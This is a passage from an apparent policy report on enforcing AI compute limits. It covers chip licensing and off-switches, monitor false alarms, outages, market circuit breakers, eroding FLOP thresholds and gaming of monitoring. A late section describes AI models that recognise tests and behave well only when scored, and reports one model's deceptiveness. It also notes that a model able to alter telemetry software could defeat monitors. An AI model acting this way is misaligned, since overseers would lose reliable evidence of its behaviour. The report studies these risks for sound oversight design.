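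The split also limits a licence's budget to units the chip can count, such as FLOP, tokens or running time. Attestation can establish which model ran and how much computing it used, but not whether the result hurt anyone. Chandra and colleagues leave that question to people, with a period for challenges and an appeal. They also want a halt to mean a pause and a review rather than an instant kill switch, because companies would be more willing to accept this and because somebody could manipulate a kill switch.

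In their model, the slow decision belongs to the people whom the agent affects. Supporters and objectors contribute money, and the strength of each side is

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one person's contribution. Five supporters who give 4 each have a strength of (5 × 2)² = 100. A single objector who gives 36 has a strength of 36, even though 36 is more than the supporters' total of 20. The formula therefore rewards the number of people on a side more than their wealth. The agent starts only if the supporters are strong enough in absolute terms and lead by a set margin, and it may continue on a smaller margin, so small changes of opinion don't keep switching it on and off. More support buys more computing, up to a safety ceiling that no amount of money can raise.

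This is a mathematical model of deployed agents, and Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from it. They consider manipulation the main unsolved problem, since an agent that talks to the people who vote on its budget can try to influence them. The two loops don't depend on the vote. A regulator could set the example cluster's budgets itself and use the same licence and counter.

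### Which design to build first

| Design | Readiness | Chips already installed | Physical tampering | Damage to lawful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing in firmware | Detailed design for existing chips | An update could cover them, if the owners install it | Weak | Work stops if a renewal fails; each restart wastes the unused budget |
| Embedded off-switches | Outline of the circuits | Need replacing | Strong on paper, because each chip has thousands of locks | The same stoppages, plus any faulty blocks |
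| FlexHEG | Architecture only | Need replacing, or rebuilding inside an enclosure | Depends on one enclosure | Unknown slowdown; a false intrusion alarm may destroy the chip |
| Dynamic throttling | Simulated on a model of one chip | Need replacing | Assumed impossible | AI work slows down; most other work is much less affected |

The tamper resistance a chip needs depends on the attacker. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid licensing costs to attack the firmware and the licence checks, which existing security features can largely prevent. Well-funded criminal groups could measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. Governments could edit individual chips, but editing thousands would be impractical even for them. They could do more damage by planting a weakness at the factory. This would affect an entire production run and could defeat all 10,000 blocks on every chip.

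Ansari concludes that a lock can be breakable as long as breaking it costs companies and criminals more than complying, and a government can't break it without leaving evidence. Human inspectors are then needed to look for that evidence. CNAS similarly thought that a first generation of moderately secure chips could be adequate where occasional physical inspections were possible.

Time is the larger obstacle. In 2024, Petrie thought that firmware licensing could be ready within a year and a hardware version in two to four years. In April 2026, Ansari still rated hardware-enforced licensing, off-switches and FlexHEG as needing research and development, a category for ideas without working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate from the CNAS report that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If the work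 began in January 2027, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari warns that the plan also depends on chip production staying concentrated in a few companies for that long, since buyers could otherwise turn to manufacturers that don't install the locks.

Older chips would keep working without a licence, but their share of total computing power would shrink quickly. Petrie cites an estimate that the computing power of all Nvidia chips in use doubles every ten months. If that growth continued and every new chip had a lock, chips without one would provide less than 4% of the total after four years. There could still be hundreds of thousands of these unlocked accelerators, far more than a hidden run would need.

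Governments could speed up the change by rewarding companies that install the locks. In December 2024, CNAS proposed that the US Commerce Department define a set of security features and exempt exported chips that have them from new restrictions. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests requiring a firmware update for favourable treatment in future purchases or for warranty coverage. Petrie would also use the same signed licences for the firmware and hardware versions. An authority could then practise issuing licences on time with the firmware version, which a skilled attacker could still unlock, years before the stronger hardware arrived.

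## False alarms, missed breaches and outages

A secure gate still depends on a judgement about whether a workload breaks the rule, and that judgement can be wrong even when everyone is honest. A developer may miscount a run and exceed the limit without noticing. A clerk may register a permit under the wrong number, which makes a lawful run look illegal. The software that checks permits may crash.

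### Rare breaches and frequent alarms

Suppose a monitor classifies 10,000 jobs, 10 of which break the rule, and gets 95% of the breaches and 95% of the lawful jobs right. These figures are assumptions, since nobody has published a real breach rate. The monitor flags

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 breaches

9,990 × 0.05 = 499.5 lawful jobs

or 509 jobs in all. Only 1.9% of them, about one in 54, are real breaches. The monitor also misses half a breach on average.

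Most flags are false because lawful jobs outnumber breaches by 999 to 1. If b is the share of jobs in breach, s the share of breaches the monitor catches and f the share of lawful jobs it wrongly flags, the probability that a flagged job is a breach is

p = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

The false-positive rate f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the flags to be correct. Rahman and Tajdari measured a rate of 3.06% on samples of non-training work, and at that rate the monitor would still wrongly flag about 306 of these jobs.

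Checking fewer jobs may help more than building a better classifier. Billing records can rule out any job too small to come near 10^25 FLOP, with almost no error. If that left 200 large jobs, including all 10 breaches, the same classifier would flag on average 9.5 breaches and 9.5 lawful jobs, so half of its flags would be correct.

### Checking the same job every hour

A continuous monitor judges each job many times. Suppose it checks the example run every hour, wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of checks, and makes each error independently of the others. A 29-day run goes through 696 checks, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

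1 − 0.999^696 ≈ 50%

If every alarm stops the job, a lawful developer whose job is checked hourly has about a 50% chance of at least one wrongful stop. Checking every minute at the same error rate would produce about 42 false alarms during the run. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 1%, the hourly monitor would need an error rate of no more than about one in 69,000 checks.

In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. A lawful job with an unusual pattern of power use will probably look just as odd an hour later. Fewer developers would be wrongly stopped than if errors were independent, but those few would be stopped repeatedly, and restarting the job wouldn't help.

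The same reasoning applies to missed breaches. If a monitor's errors were independent and it caught 95% of breaches at each check, only one breach in 400 would get past two checks in a row. But a breach that consistently looks like ordinary work may get through all 696 checks.

### Confirmation, delay and review

A designer can reduce false stops by requiring more evidence before the gate acts, at the price of speed or of more missed breaches.

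If errors are independent, waiting for two alarms in a row before stopping a workload cuts the chance of a wrongful stop during the example run from 50% to about 0.07%, but delays action on a real breach by an hour. A longer delay also gives temporary disturbances time to end, but allows more computation before the stop. In three hours, a workload could do about 0.4% of the threshold amount of computation on the example cluster and about 4% on a cluster of 100,000 chips.

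A separate instrument, such as a power probe alongside the chip's own telemetry, adds little delay if both run continuously. Suppose it is also right 95% of the time and its errors are independent of the classifier's. If the gate flags a job only when both the instrument and the classifier do, it flags about 25 lawful jobs instead of 500, but catches only 9 of the 10 breaches.

Two monitors can give the same wrong reading if they share a fault. On 20 October 2026, a Google data centre in London lost one of its two main electricity feeds after engineers had disconnected the other for repairs (Google Cloud, 2026). Two controllers, one of them a spare, should have started the backup generators. Both ran the same program and read the same sensors, which measured voltage on the far side of an open switch, so both registered a healthy supply and left the generators off. They also blocked the staff's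 attempt to switch the supply remotely. The batteries ran out about seven minutes after the power failed, and the disruption lasted just over six hours. A power probe and a telemetry reader that used the same classifier could likewise fail together.

Human review is slower, usually taking hours or days, but a reviewer can use information that no sensor records, for example by telephoning the developer or finding a permit that a clerk registered under the wrong number. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, a workload that keeps running during a day's review uses about a third of the compute threshold.

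### Too many alerts for the reviewers

If the 10,000 jobs arrived every day and each flag took 20 minutes to review, the 509 flags would need about 170 hours of work, or 21 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Each reviewer would handle 24 flags a day and see a real breach about every other day. A reviewer who cleared every flag without opening it would be right 98% of the time, and would look excellent to a manager who checked only the error rate.

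With 16 reviewers, about 125 flags would go unread each day. If unread flags expire without action, roughly two breaches a day continue. If they stop the jobs, about 123 lawful jobs stop each day. If they wait in a queue, the backlog grows to more than three days' work within two weeks, and a breach on a 100,000-chip cluster could then be over before anyone reads its flag.

The office could rank flags by the size of the run and its distance from the limit, and merge repeated alarms about the same job. Raising the alarm threshold would also reduce the workload, but the monitor would miss more breaches. To test directly whether reviewers are checking flags carefully or approving them automatically, the office could insert a few fake breaches each week and count how many they catch.

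Extra reviewers do not help if nobody is sure whether a person or the monitor should stop the job. OpenAI blamed this confusion for the delay in its September incident.

### When a stop is worth its cost

A monitor supplies a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the gate closes. The usual rule in decision theory is to stop the job if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability of a breach given the evidence, H the harm that stopping now would avoid, and C the cost of stopping a lawful job. The right-hand side is the expected cost of a wrongful stop.

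For the example cluster, C is $20,000 in rent for an hour's hold and $480,000 for a day's pause. The table shows how much harm a stop must avoid to be worth those costs. It uses the assumed breach rate and 95% accuracy from above and assumes the signals are independent.

| Evidence | Probability of a breach | Harm that justifies a one-hour hold | Harm that justifies a one-day pause |
|---|---|---|---|
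| None | 0.1% | $20 million | $480 million |
| One signal | 1.9% | $1.1 million | $25 million |
| Two signals | 27% | $55,000 | $1.3 million |
| Three signals | 87% | $2,900 | $70,000 |

A weak signal can therefore justify a short hold but not a long pause. This is a reason to use graded responses, which a software gate can provide. These costs include only rent. If the cluster also serves customers, C must include their losses too.

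H is the average harm that a pause would prevent per breach, and it is much harder to estimate than C. If one breach in 10,000 would lead to a $10 billion disaster that a pause would prevent, H is $1 million, and a single signal would just fail to justify even a one-hour hold. A regulator who set H at the full $10 billion would be assuming that every breach leads to the disaster and that a pause always prevents it. A one-day pause would then be worthwhile whenever the probability of a breach exceeded about 0.005%. Because even an unflagged job has a probability of 0.1%, the formula would justify stopping every job, with or without a monitor.

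H also depends on when the gate acts. If the developer has already copied the weights, stopping the job avoids much less harm. For a rule about total computation, waiting an hour for a second signal loses almost nothing, so waiting usually makes sense. But an AI agent that is about to attack an outside computer may finish within seconds, in which case the gate has to act on a single signal or lose most of the benefit of acting.

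### Failing open and failing closed

The decision rule needs a reading. If the monitor crashes or the network fails, the gate has none and must fail open or closed.

The argument for letting workloads run when the monitor fails (failing open) is that most work is lawful, so blocking it would do far more damage than the breaches the monitor might have caught. The argument for blocking workloads instead (failing closed) is that some breaches do irreversible harm, and that failing open gives people a reason to crash the monitor.

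A monitor that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. Under the permit rule, if the gate fails closed for that long, the example cluster loses about $175,000 in rent. If it fails open, computation equal to at most 1.2% of the threshold goes unchecked, and the monitor can add it to the total afterwards if the cluster kept its own records. Failing open looks better here, provided it has a time limit. The gate could let running jobs continue for a day and then stop them, much as an expiring chip licence does. New jobs could wait from the start of the outage, because they have no work to lose.

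Failing closed makes more sense for a gate on AI agents, which can do damage quickly, and OpenAI chose it for Control Room. On 27 February 2026, according to Google Cloud, a faulty configuration change reduced the capacity of the safety filtering service that all of Google's Gemini models use. Many customers' requests returned errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes. The system in effect failed closed, because those customers got no answers rather than unfiltered ones.

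### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

The best-documented failure of a large software gate happened at Google in June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from an affected customer, reprints Google's incident report. The fault was in Service Control, software that does much the same job as a gate for AI workloads would. It checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised, complies with policy and stays within the customer's quota.

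On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. Engineers installed the code one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only when it met a certain kind of policy, and no such policy existed yet. The installation therefore went smoothly in every region without testing the faulty part. The code lacked proper error handling and had no feature flag, which would have let Google turn on the check gradually. It did have a "red button" for turning the check off.

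At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change containing blank fields entered the database. The system copied it around the world within seconds because quotas apply globally. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Requests that it couldn't check failed, although nobody had decided that the gate should fail closed.

The engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. They had the red button ready after about 25 minutes and finished applying it within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded their shared database. The software did not make each copy wait for a random and increasing time before trying again, as it should have. Engineers had to slow the restarts by hand, and recovery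 there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Some products took longer, and Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) recorded the incident as lasting 7 hours and 27 minutes.

TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reports that the outage affected Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar and outside services such as Spotify. But BTW Media's *One policy, every region* notes that the primary failure did not directly affect existing streaming and infrastructure resources. A training job already running on rented servers might therefore have continued, while one that needed a new permission could have failed. If the example run had to renew its permission once every 24 hours, a renewal would have about an 11% chance of falling within a gap of 2 hours and 40 minutes.

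Regulators would have to update their own gates too, for instance when a threshold changes or a permit expires, and a blank field in one update could stop lawful work across a country. Google promised to spread global data in stages, with enough time to detect problems. A regulator could do the same by updating one cluster first, but different clusters would then be under different rules for a few days. An urgent order to stop dangerous work would have to skip those stages, so the most important updates would get the least testing.

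The quickest repair was to bypass the faulty quota check. Google did this to restore service, according to its first short report, which TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) reproduces. Running without a commercial quota check for a few hours may do little harm. Bypassing a check on a legal limit for AI training would leave the limit unenforced, so somebody needs the authority to order the bypass at short notice and a duty to review what ran while the check was off.

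Google also promised to redesign Service Control so that it fails open, meaning it lets requests through when a check fails, and to keep new code disabled until someone switches it on. These changes make sense for quotas, but a regulator could adopt the staged updates and the off-switch without letting its own system fail open.

### One monitor for many clusters

Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down the system that publishes such notices. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud too, so they lost it along with the services it monitored. Google has since promised to keep its monitoring and communication running when its main systems fail. An authority would also need to keep its monitoring separate from the clusters it watches, since a monitor running on the same cluster may stop reporting just when something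 goes wrong.

A supplier can expose its customers to a shared weakness that they don't see. Persona's *Widespread platform outage due to Google Cloud issues* (2025) describes an outage of the company's online identity verification service. A compute provider that relied on Persona could have been unable to check new customers that day, even if it had no servers at Google.

Suppose ten compute providers each run their own monitor, and each monitor is down for nine hours a year at unrelated times. The authority will often be unable to monitor one provider, but almost never two at once. If all ten buy monitoring from the same vendor, their monitors may still be down for only nine hours a year, but they will all be down at the same time. During those hours, workloads at all ten providers will run unmonitored if the gates fail open, or stop if the gates fail closed. A mistake in the vendor's classifier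 would also produce the same false alarms at every provider.

Using several vendors reduces this risk, though the authority has to pay for more than one system and settle disagreements between them. The systems also need to fail independently. Two monitoring companies that rent servers from the same cloud provider, or license the same classifier, offer little more protection than the two controllers in London did.

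### Automatic halts in stock markets

The widest gates, such as the proposed "Compute Pause Button", would pause many clusters at once. Nobody has tried this with AI, but stock markets have automatic gates that can halt trading in a single security or across the whole market.

American share prices plunged at the opening on 24 August 2015. *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a staff study by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, reports that SPY was already down more than 5% before regular trading began. SPY is a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of big American companies.

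A mechanism called Limit Up-Limit Down pauses trading in a security when its price moves outside a permitted band. It caused 1,278 pauses that day, as InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) recounts. Of these, 1,058 fell on just 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that trade like shares, while 80% of such products had none. In a sample of 462 funds examined in SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), 90 had at least one pause, 50 had more than four, and one had 11. (The covering memo gives 90 as the number with no pauses, but the attached figures contradict it.)

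*Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) reports that 60% of the pauses came while prices were recovering from their lows. SEC staff found that narrow price limits on the exchange NYSE Arca had slowed the rebound after a pause and may have caused further pauses, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says*. A compute gate could also pause a job repeatedly if restarting it produced a burst of activity that the monitor flagged as suspicious.

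The market-wide halt, by contrast, failed to trigger. It pauses all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. SPY fell 7.8%, but the official index showed a fall of only 5.2%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the staff study's summary, explains the difference. The index used prices from each company's home exchange. Five minutes after the market opened, the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of its companies in the index, and the calculation still used Friday's closing prices for the rest.

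The missed halt may have done no harm. SPY was back above its opening price by 9:40, so a 15-minute pause would probably have interrupted the rebound. But old or missing data could just as easily cause errors in a compute monitor. If a tenth of the servers in a run stopped reporting and the monitor counted them as idle, a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP would register as about 9.5 × 10^24, just under the limit. The monitor should record those readings as missing, and the rule should specify how many may be missing before somebody investigates.

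The mechanism for single securities sometimes used an inaccurate reference price to set the permitted price band. Pauses fell sharply after the exchanges corrected this, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12* puts the reduction in unnecessary pauses at about 75%, though NYSE had helped design the correction. Later changes required an auction before trading could resume, to make the new price less likely to trigger another pause. The SEC made the scheme permanent in 2019, after a six-year pilot. Its economists had found some evidence, depending on the method they used, that the scheme reduced extreme temporary price swings more than the earlier single-share halts had.

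From the start of 2016, China paused stock trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5%, and ended trading for the day when it moved 7%. On 4 January the index fell 5%, and investors hurried to sell before a 7% fall could lock them in. When trading resumed, the index reached that limit in seven minutes (Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016)). On 7 January both halts came within 14 minutes of trading (Quartz's *It took only 14 trading minutes to break China's stock market today*). The authorities suspended the system that night, after four days, which made it the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of China's markets (Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016)).

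The regulator's spokesman denied that the circuit breaker was the main cause of the fall but conceded that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Analysts thought the two limits were too low and too close together. The regulator also acknowledged that the circuit breaker had amplified the market's swings, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. Two days of trading are too little evidence to tell how far prices would have fallen without the halts, but the rush to sell after the first pause fits the view that the halts deepened the fall.

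AI developers have less reason than shareholders to hurry towards a fixed limit on total computation, because a faster run only reaches it sooner. But if developers could see a general pause coming, they might rent every spare chip and try to finish their runs first. With two days' notice, a developer with 100,000 chips could complete almost 70% of a run of 10^25 FLOP.

Stopping some clusters can also disrupt others that the gate did not stop. When the London data centre lost power, customers' systems moved their work to neighbouring data centres, which ran short of capacity and began returning errors. An authority that paused a cluster serving inference would need to know where its customers' work would move and whether the remaining clusters could handle it.

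## When the measurements stop tracking the risk

The permit rule limits FLOP as a proxy for how dangerous a model is, which no instrument can measure. The proxy works as long as more training computation makes models more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. If either connection weakens, FLOP becomes a poorer guide for regulators and the limit protects less, even if the monitor counts every operation in a training run correctly.

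A proxy can become a less accurate measure of risk through technical change or adaptation. Technical change lets developers get the same capability from less computation, even if they don't know about the rule. Adaptation happens when people or systems change their behaviour because somebody is measuring it. A regulator can offset technical change by updating the limit, but developers will adapt to the new limit too.

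### How fast a threshold ages

Researchers express algorithmic efficiency as the yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability. If that computation falls by a factor g each year, a capability that needs C₀ today will need, after t years,

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

If efficiency triples every year, a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today will need 10^25 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24, in two years. The example cluster could finish that run in a little over three days instead of 29, and the run would end well short of the first warning at 50% of the limit.

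Estimates of g vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates for the main stage of training, with central values between 3 and 20. Its author's best guess for all training is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 60, which would halve the required computation every two months.

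The table applies these rates to a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today, with chips at 40% utilisation.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after two years | H100s needed for a 29-day run | Time until one H100 could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2,500 | 9.6 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 6.1 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^23 | 280 | 3.7 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^23 | 100 | 2.9 years |
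| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^21 | 3 | 1.6 years |

After two years, the highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of 900. The last column is only an extrapolation. It assumes that the trend continues and that the model fits on one chip, but a large model would not fit.

The estimates differ so much because the data are poor. Researchers need each model's training computation, capability and release date, but companies often keep the training computation secret. Benchmark scores can also mislead, since developers may tune a model to do well on them. Comparing individual models can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolated over a year, that would imply a 5^12-fold gain in efficiency, or about 240 million times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns against treating such a gap as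 algorithmic progress.

Some of the measured gain also comes from distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. But somebody has to train the larger model first, so distillation helps followers catch up more than it helps leaders move ahead. The higher estimates may therefore be more relevant to a rule meant to stop a capability from spreading than to one meant to stop it from appearing. Distillation can't be the whole explanation, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found fast progress.

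A binding limit on computation might slow the algorithmic progress that makes the limit less effective over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations could account for most of the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more as runs get larger. In one comparison, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If large runs produce much of the progress, limiting their size would prevent some of it. The evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the EU threshold.

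Meanwhile, the largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year and have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A fixed limit of 10^25 can therefore cover models that are no longer among the most advanced, while still missing efficient models trained with less compute. Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26. Raising it makes sense if the law is aimed at whichever models lead the field, but the threshold has to fall if the law is aimed at a fixed level of danger.

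### Computation outside the training run

The final training run is only part of the computing that goes into a model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models it never released. A competitor who learns which ideas worked can skip much of that exploration and reach a similar result at a fraction of the cost.

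A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or produces several answers and picks the best, but this extra computing doesn't change its training FLOP. Rough estimates suggest that running models after training, known as inference, takes up a large share of AI computing. Epoch AI, using projections reported in the press, puts Anthropic's computing costs for 2025 at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference, which is about 40% of the total. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, cites Deloitte figures that put inference at a third of all AI computing in 2023, half in 2025 and an expected two-thirds in 2026.

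The data on what the chips could do are better. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, while peak 8-bit computing speed rose only 2.6 times. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, and the 90% interval for the growth in capacity as 4.2 to 5.1. The capacity index estimates how many long agent tasks a chip could serve at once, which depends on its memory and its links to other chips as well as its speed. One Nvidia GB300 counts as eight H200s on this index, though its advantage in peak speed is much smaller. In a check with one real model, the GB300 achieved about half the calculated rate.

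This divergence affects export rules as well as training limits. Inference capacity per unit of peak speed rose by a factor of 4.6 / 2.6, or about 1.8. The American remote-access rule sets its limit in TPP, which is based on peak speed. If a customer stayed just under that limit and its chips matched the world average, it could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

Regulators could limit inference instead of training, but they would have to watch much smaller installations. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs for training and only a few to run. Barnett therefore considers it far easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to contain it afterwards.

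Developers also reuse finished models. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of new data, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to research that Ansari cites. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is at most 10^23 FLOP, or seven hours on the example cluster. Under a rule that counts only the new computation, the job looks very small. If the rule also counts the original training, every small firm that adapts a large model to its own documents appears to have done a large training run. Neither count shows whether the fine-tuning made the model more dangerous.

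### Training across distant sites

Monitoring is easiest when a large run needs thousands of chips in one place, joined by fast links. Newer training methods let groups of chips work separately for longer before they exchange results. The groups of chips that trained INTELLECT-1, for instance, synchronised once every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues, cited by Ansari, report that start-ups have used such methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. The model in the running example is ten times that size, at 100 billion parameters. Kryś and colleagues think it unclear how well these methods can keep up with the frontier.

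Ansari warns that large training runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade if the methods keep improving. Spreading a run over twenty buildings makes it harder to detect by looking for large sites, but a complete register of chips and owners would still list every accelerator involved.

Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. The first two would bring more ordinary computing under supervision. The third would have providers examine their customers' traffic, and a capable adversary might still avoid detection.

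### Truck drivers and electronic logs

People can also make a proxy less useful by responding to it. The pollution studies described earlier found this in cities that knew the monitoring schedule. In American trucking, the response may have been dangerous.

Since 18 December 2017, the US Department of Transportation has required nearly all heavy trucks to record drivers' working hours electronically. Drivers could easily falsify the old paper logs, and tired drivers cause accidents. The department expected the devices to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

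Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested the mandate's effects in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, using data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded truck crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Many large carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them, and eight of these carriers served as the control group. The study's difference-in-differences method compares the change at small firms with the change at the control firms over the same period. This removes influences that affected both groups equally, such as a bad winter, but not those that affected only small firms.

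Hours violations fell by 43% among firms with a single truck. Violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely, rose by 26%. Crashes at small firms did not fall relative to those at large firms, and may have increased.

The researchers gave the raw figures in an earlier article in MH&L News, *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* Before the mandate, inspectors found an intentional hours violation in 10.6% of inspections of independent drivers. That share fell to 8.0% in the first months of the mandate and to 6.0% once strict enforcement began in April 2018. Over similar periods of 2017 and 2018, these drivers' unsafe-driving violations rose from 248 to 356 a week, while those of large carriers rose by only 6.5%. Independent drivers' accidents rose by 11.6%. These comparisons don't adjust for growth in freight or in the number of small firms.

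This is probably because most of these drivers are paid for the work they complete, so when the device stopped them from working extra hours, they had a reason to drive faster during the legal ones. Scott and colleagues call this offence displacement, where people commit fewer of the monitored violations and more of the others.

The evidence on crashes is weaker than some headlines suggest. The university announced the study under the headline *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, but the published abstract says only that crashes did not fall and may have risen. Critics wanted a count of crashes caused by fatigue. According to Lockridge (2022) in *ELD Mandate*, Balthrop replied that such crashes are hard to measure and that unsafe-driving violations are a less noisy sign of how drivers behave.

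Steve Bryan, who ran the data firm Vigillo, disputed the speeding result. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, he says speeding violations fell dramatically across the industry between the eight months before April 2018 and the eight months after. But about half of his "before" period came after the mandate began. His figures also combine all carriers, so speeding could have risen among the small firms that the mandate affected most, even if it fell overall.

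AI developers still earn money from capable models under a limit on training computation, so a company near the limit has more reason to invest in efficiency, better data and longer inference, all of which are legal. Those investments would speed up the technical changes that make the threshold outdated. The limit could also reduce safety work if it counts computation spent on making a model safer during training. A developer close to 10^25 FLOP could then stay under the limit by doing less of that work, and the meter would still show compliance, as the truck drivers' logs did.

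### Volkswagen, and AI systems that recognise a test

The truck drivers complied better with the monitored rule but broke others more often, whereas Volkswagen's diesel cars broke the monitored rule itself outside official tests. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the cars could recognise an official emissions test and turn on the full pollution controls during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory instruments had worked correctly, and researchers found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

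Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that lowered emissions during tests, but an AI model might come to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Training rewards a model for behaving well when it is being scored, so a model that can tell scored tasks from ordinary ones could learn to behave well mainly on the scored ones.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks, and a tester gives it 1,000 test tasks. If the model can't recognise tests, the tester should see about ten failures, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.004%. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves perfectly in them, the tester should see only about one failure, and the chance of seeing none rises to 37%. Running more tests would make the tester more likely to see a failure, but not if the model recognised all of them.

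The OpenAI cases from 2026 described earlier don't establish that this has happened. Earlier tests missed one model's faults, but that model worked alone for very long periods, so the tests may have been too short. GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptiveness is a reason to distrust a model's account of its own work, but it doesn't show that the model knew when somebody was testing it.

A model's awareness of being monitored is mainly a problem for monitors that judge behaviour. Computation draws current and advances a chip's counters whether or not the model is aware of the monitoring, though these readings are reliable only if the model can't alter the software that collects them. Tests of behavioural monitors should include tasks taken from ordinary use.

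### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to fix an outdated threshold is to revise it. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, the European Commission can change the EU threshold or add other benchmarks without full parliamentary approval. They suggest that an expert panel regularly review the threshold, using a broad set of capability tests. When a model reaches a given score with less computation than the previous record, the panel would adjust the threshold.

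If efficiency triples every year and the panel meets once a year, the limit will be up to three times too high just before each meeting, or up to ten times too high if efficiency grows tenfold. A safety margin can cover this gap, but only by catching more harmless work. After two years of tenfold gains, the limit would be 10^23 FLOP. A job of that size costs about $140,000 at the chip rental price assumed earlier. Many universities and ordinary companies could afford one, and each would need a permit. Ansari cites a warning that simply lowering thresholds to catch small, dangerous models would disrupt much legitimate research and business.

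Governments could try to slow the research that makes the measurements outdated. Barnett expects that a pause of more than a few months would need some restrictions on research into more efficient or distributed training. To enforce them, officials might keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work. This would put ordinary scientific work under state supervision, and researchers could move to countries that refused to take part. Monitoring researchers would also achieve much less once AI systems could do the research.

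A regulator can also combine signals, such as training computation, inference capacity and test scores. Evidence from trucking suggests that this can work. Bryan attributes the fall in speeding to systems that show managers how fast each truck is going, which are often installed with the electronic logs. With both hours and speed on record, a driver has less to gain from rushing. But drivers also lose more privacy, and each added signal is another proxy that can stop tracking the risk. Balthrop warned that devices limiting a truck's speed could also have side effects, such as dangerous overtaking by impatient motorists.

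Random inspections by people are harder to adapt to because an inspector can decide on arrival what to examine, but they have to be frequent to work. Among independent truck drivers, hours violations levelled off at 5% to 6% of inspections instead of disappearing. The researchers, writing in MH&L News, think this is because drivers rarely meet an inspector. Inspecting data centres often would be expensive and would expose more of a developer's secrets to outsiders.

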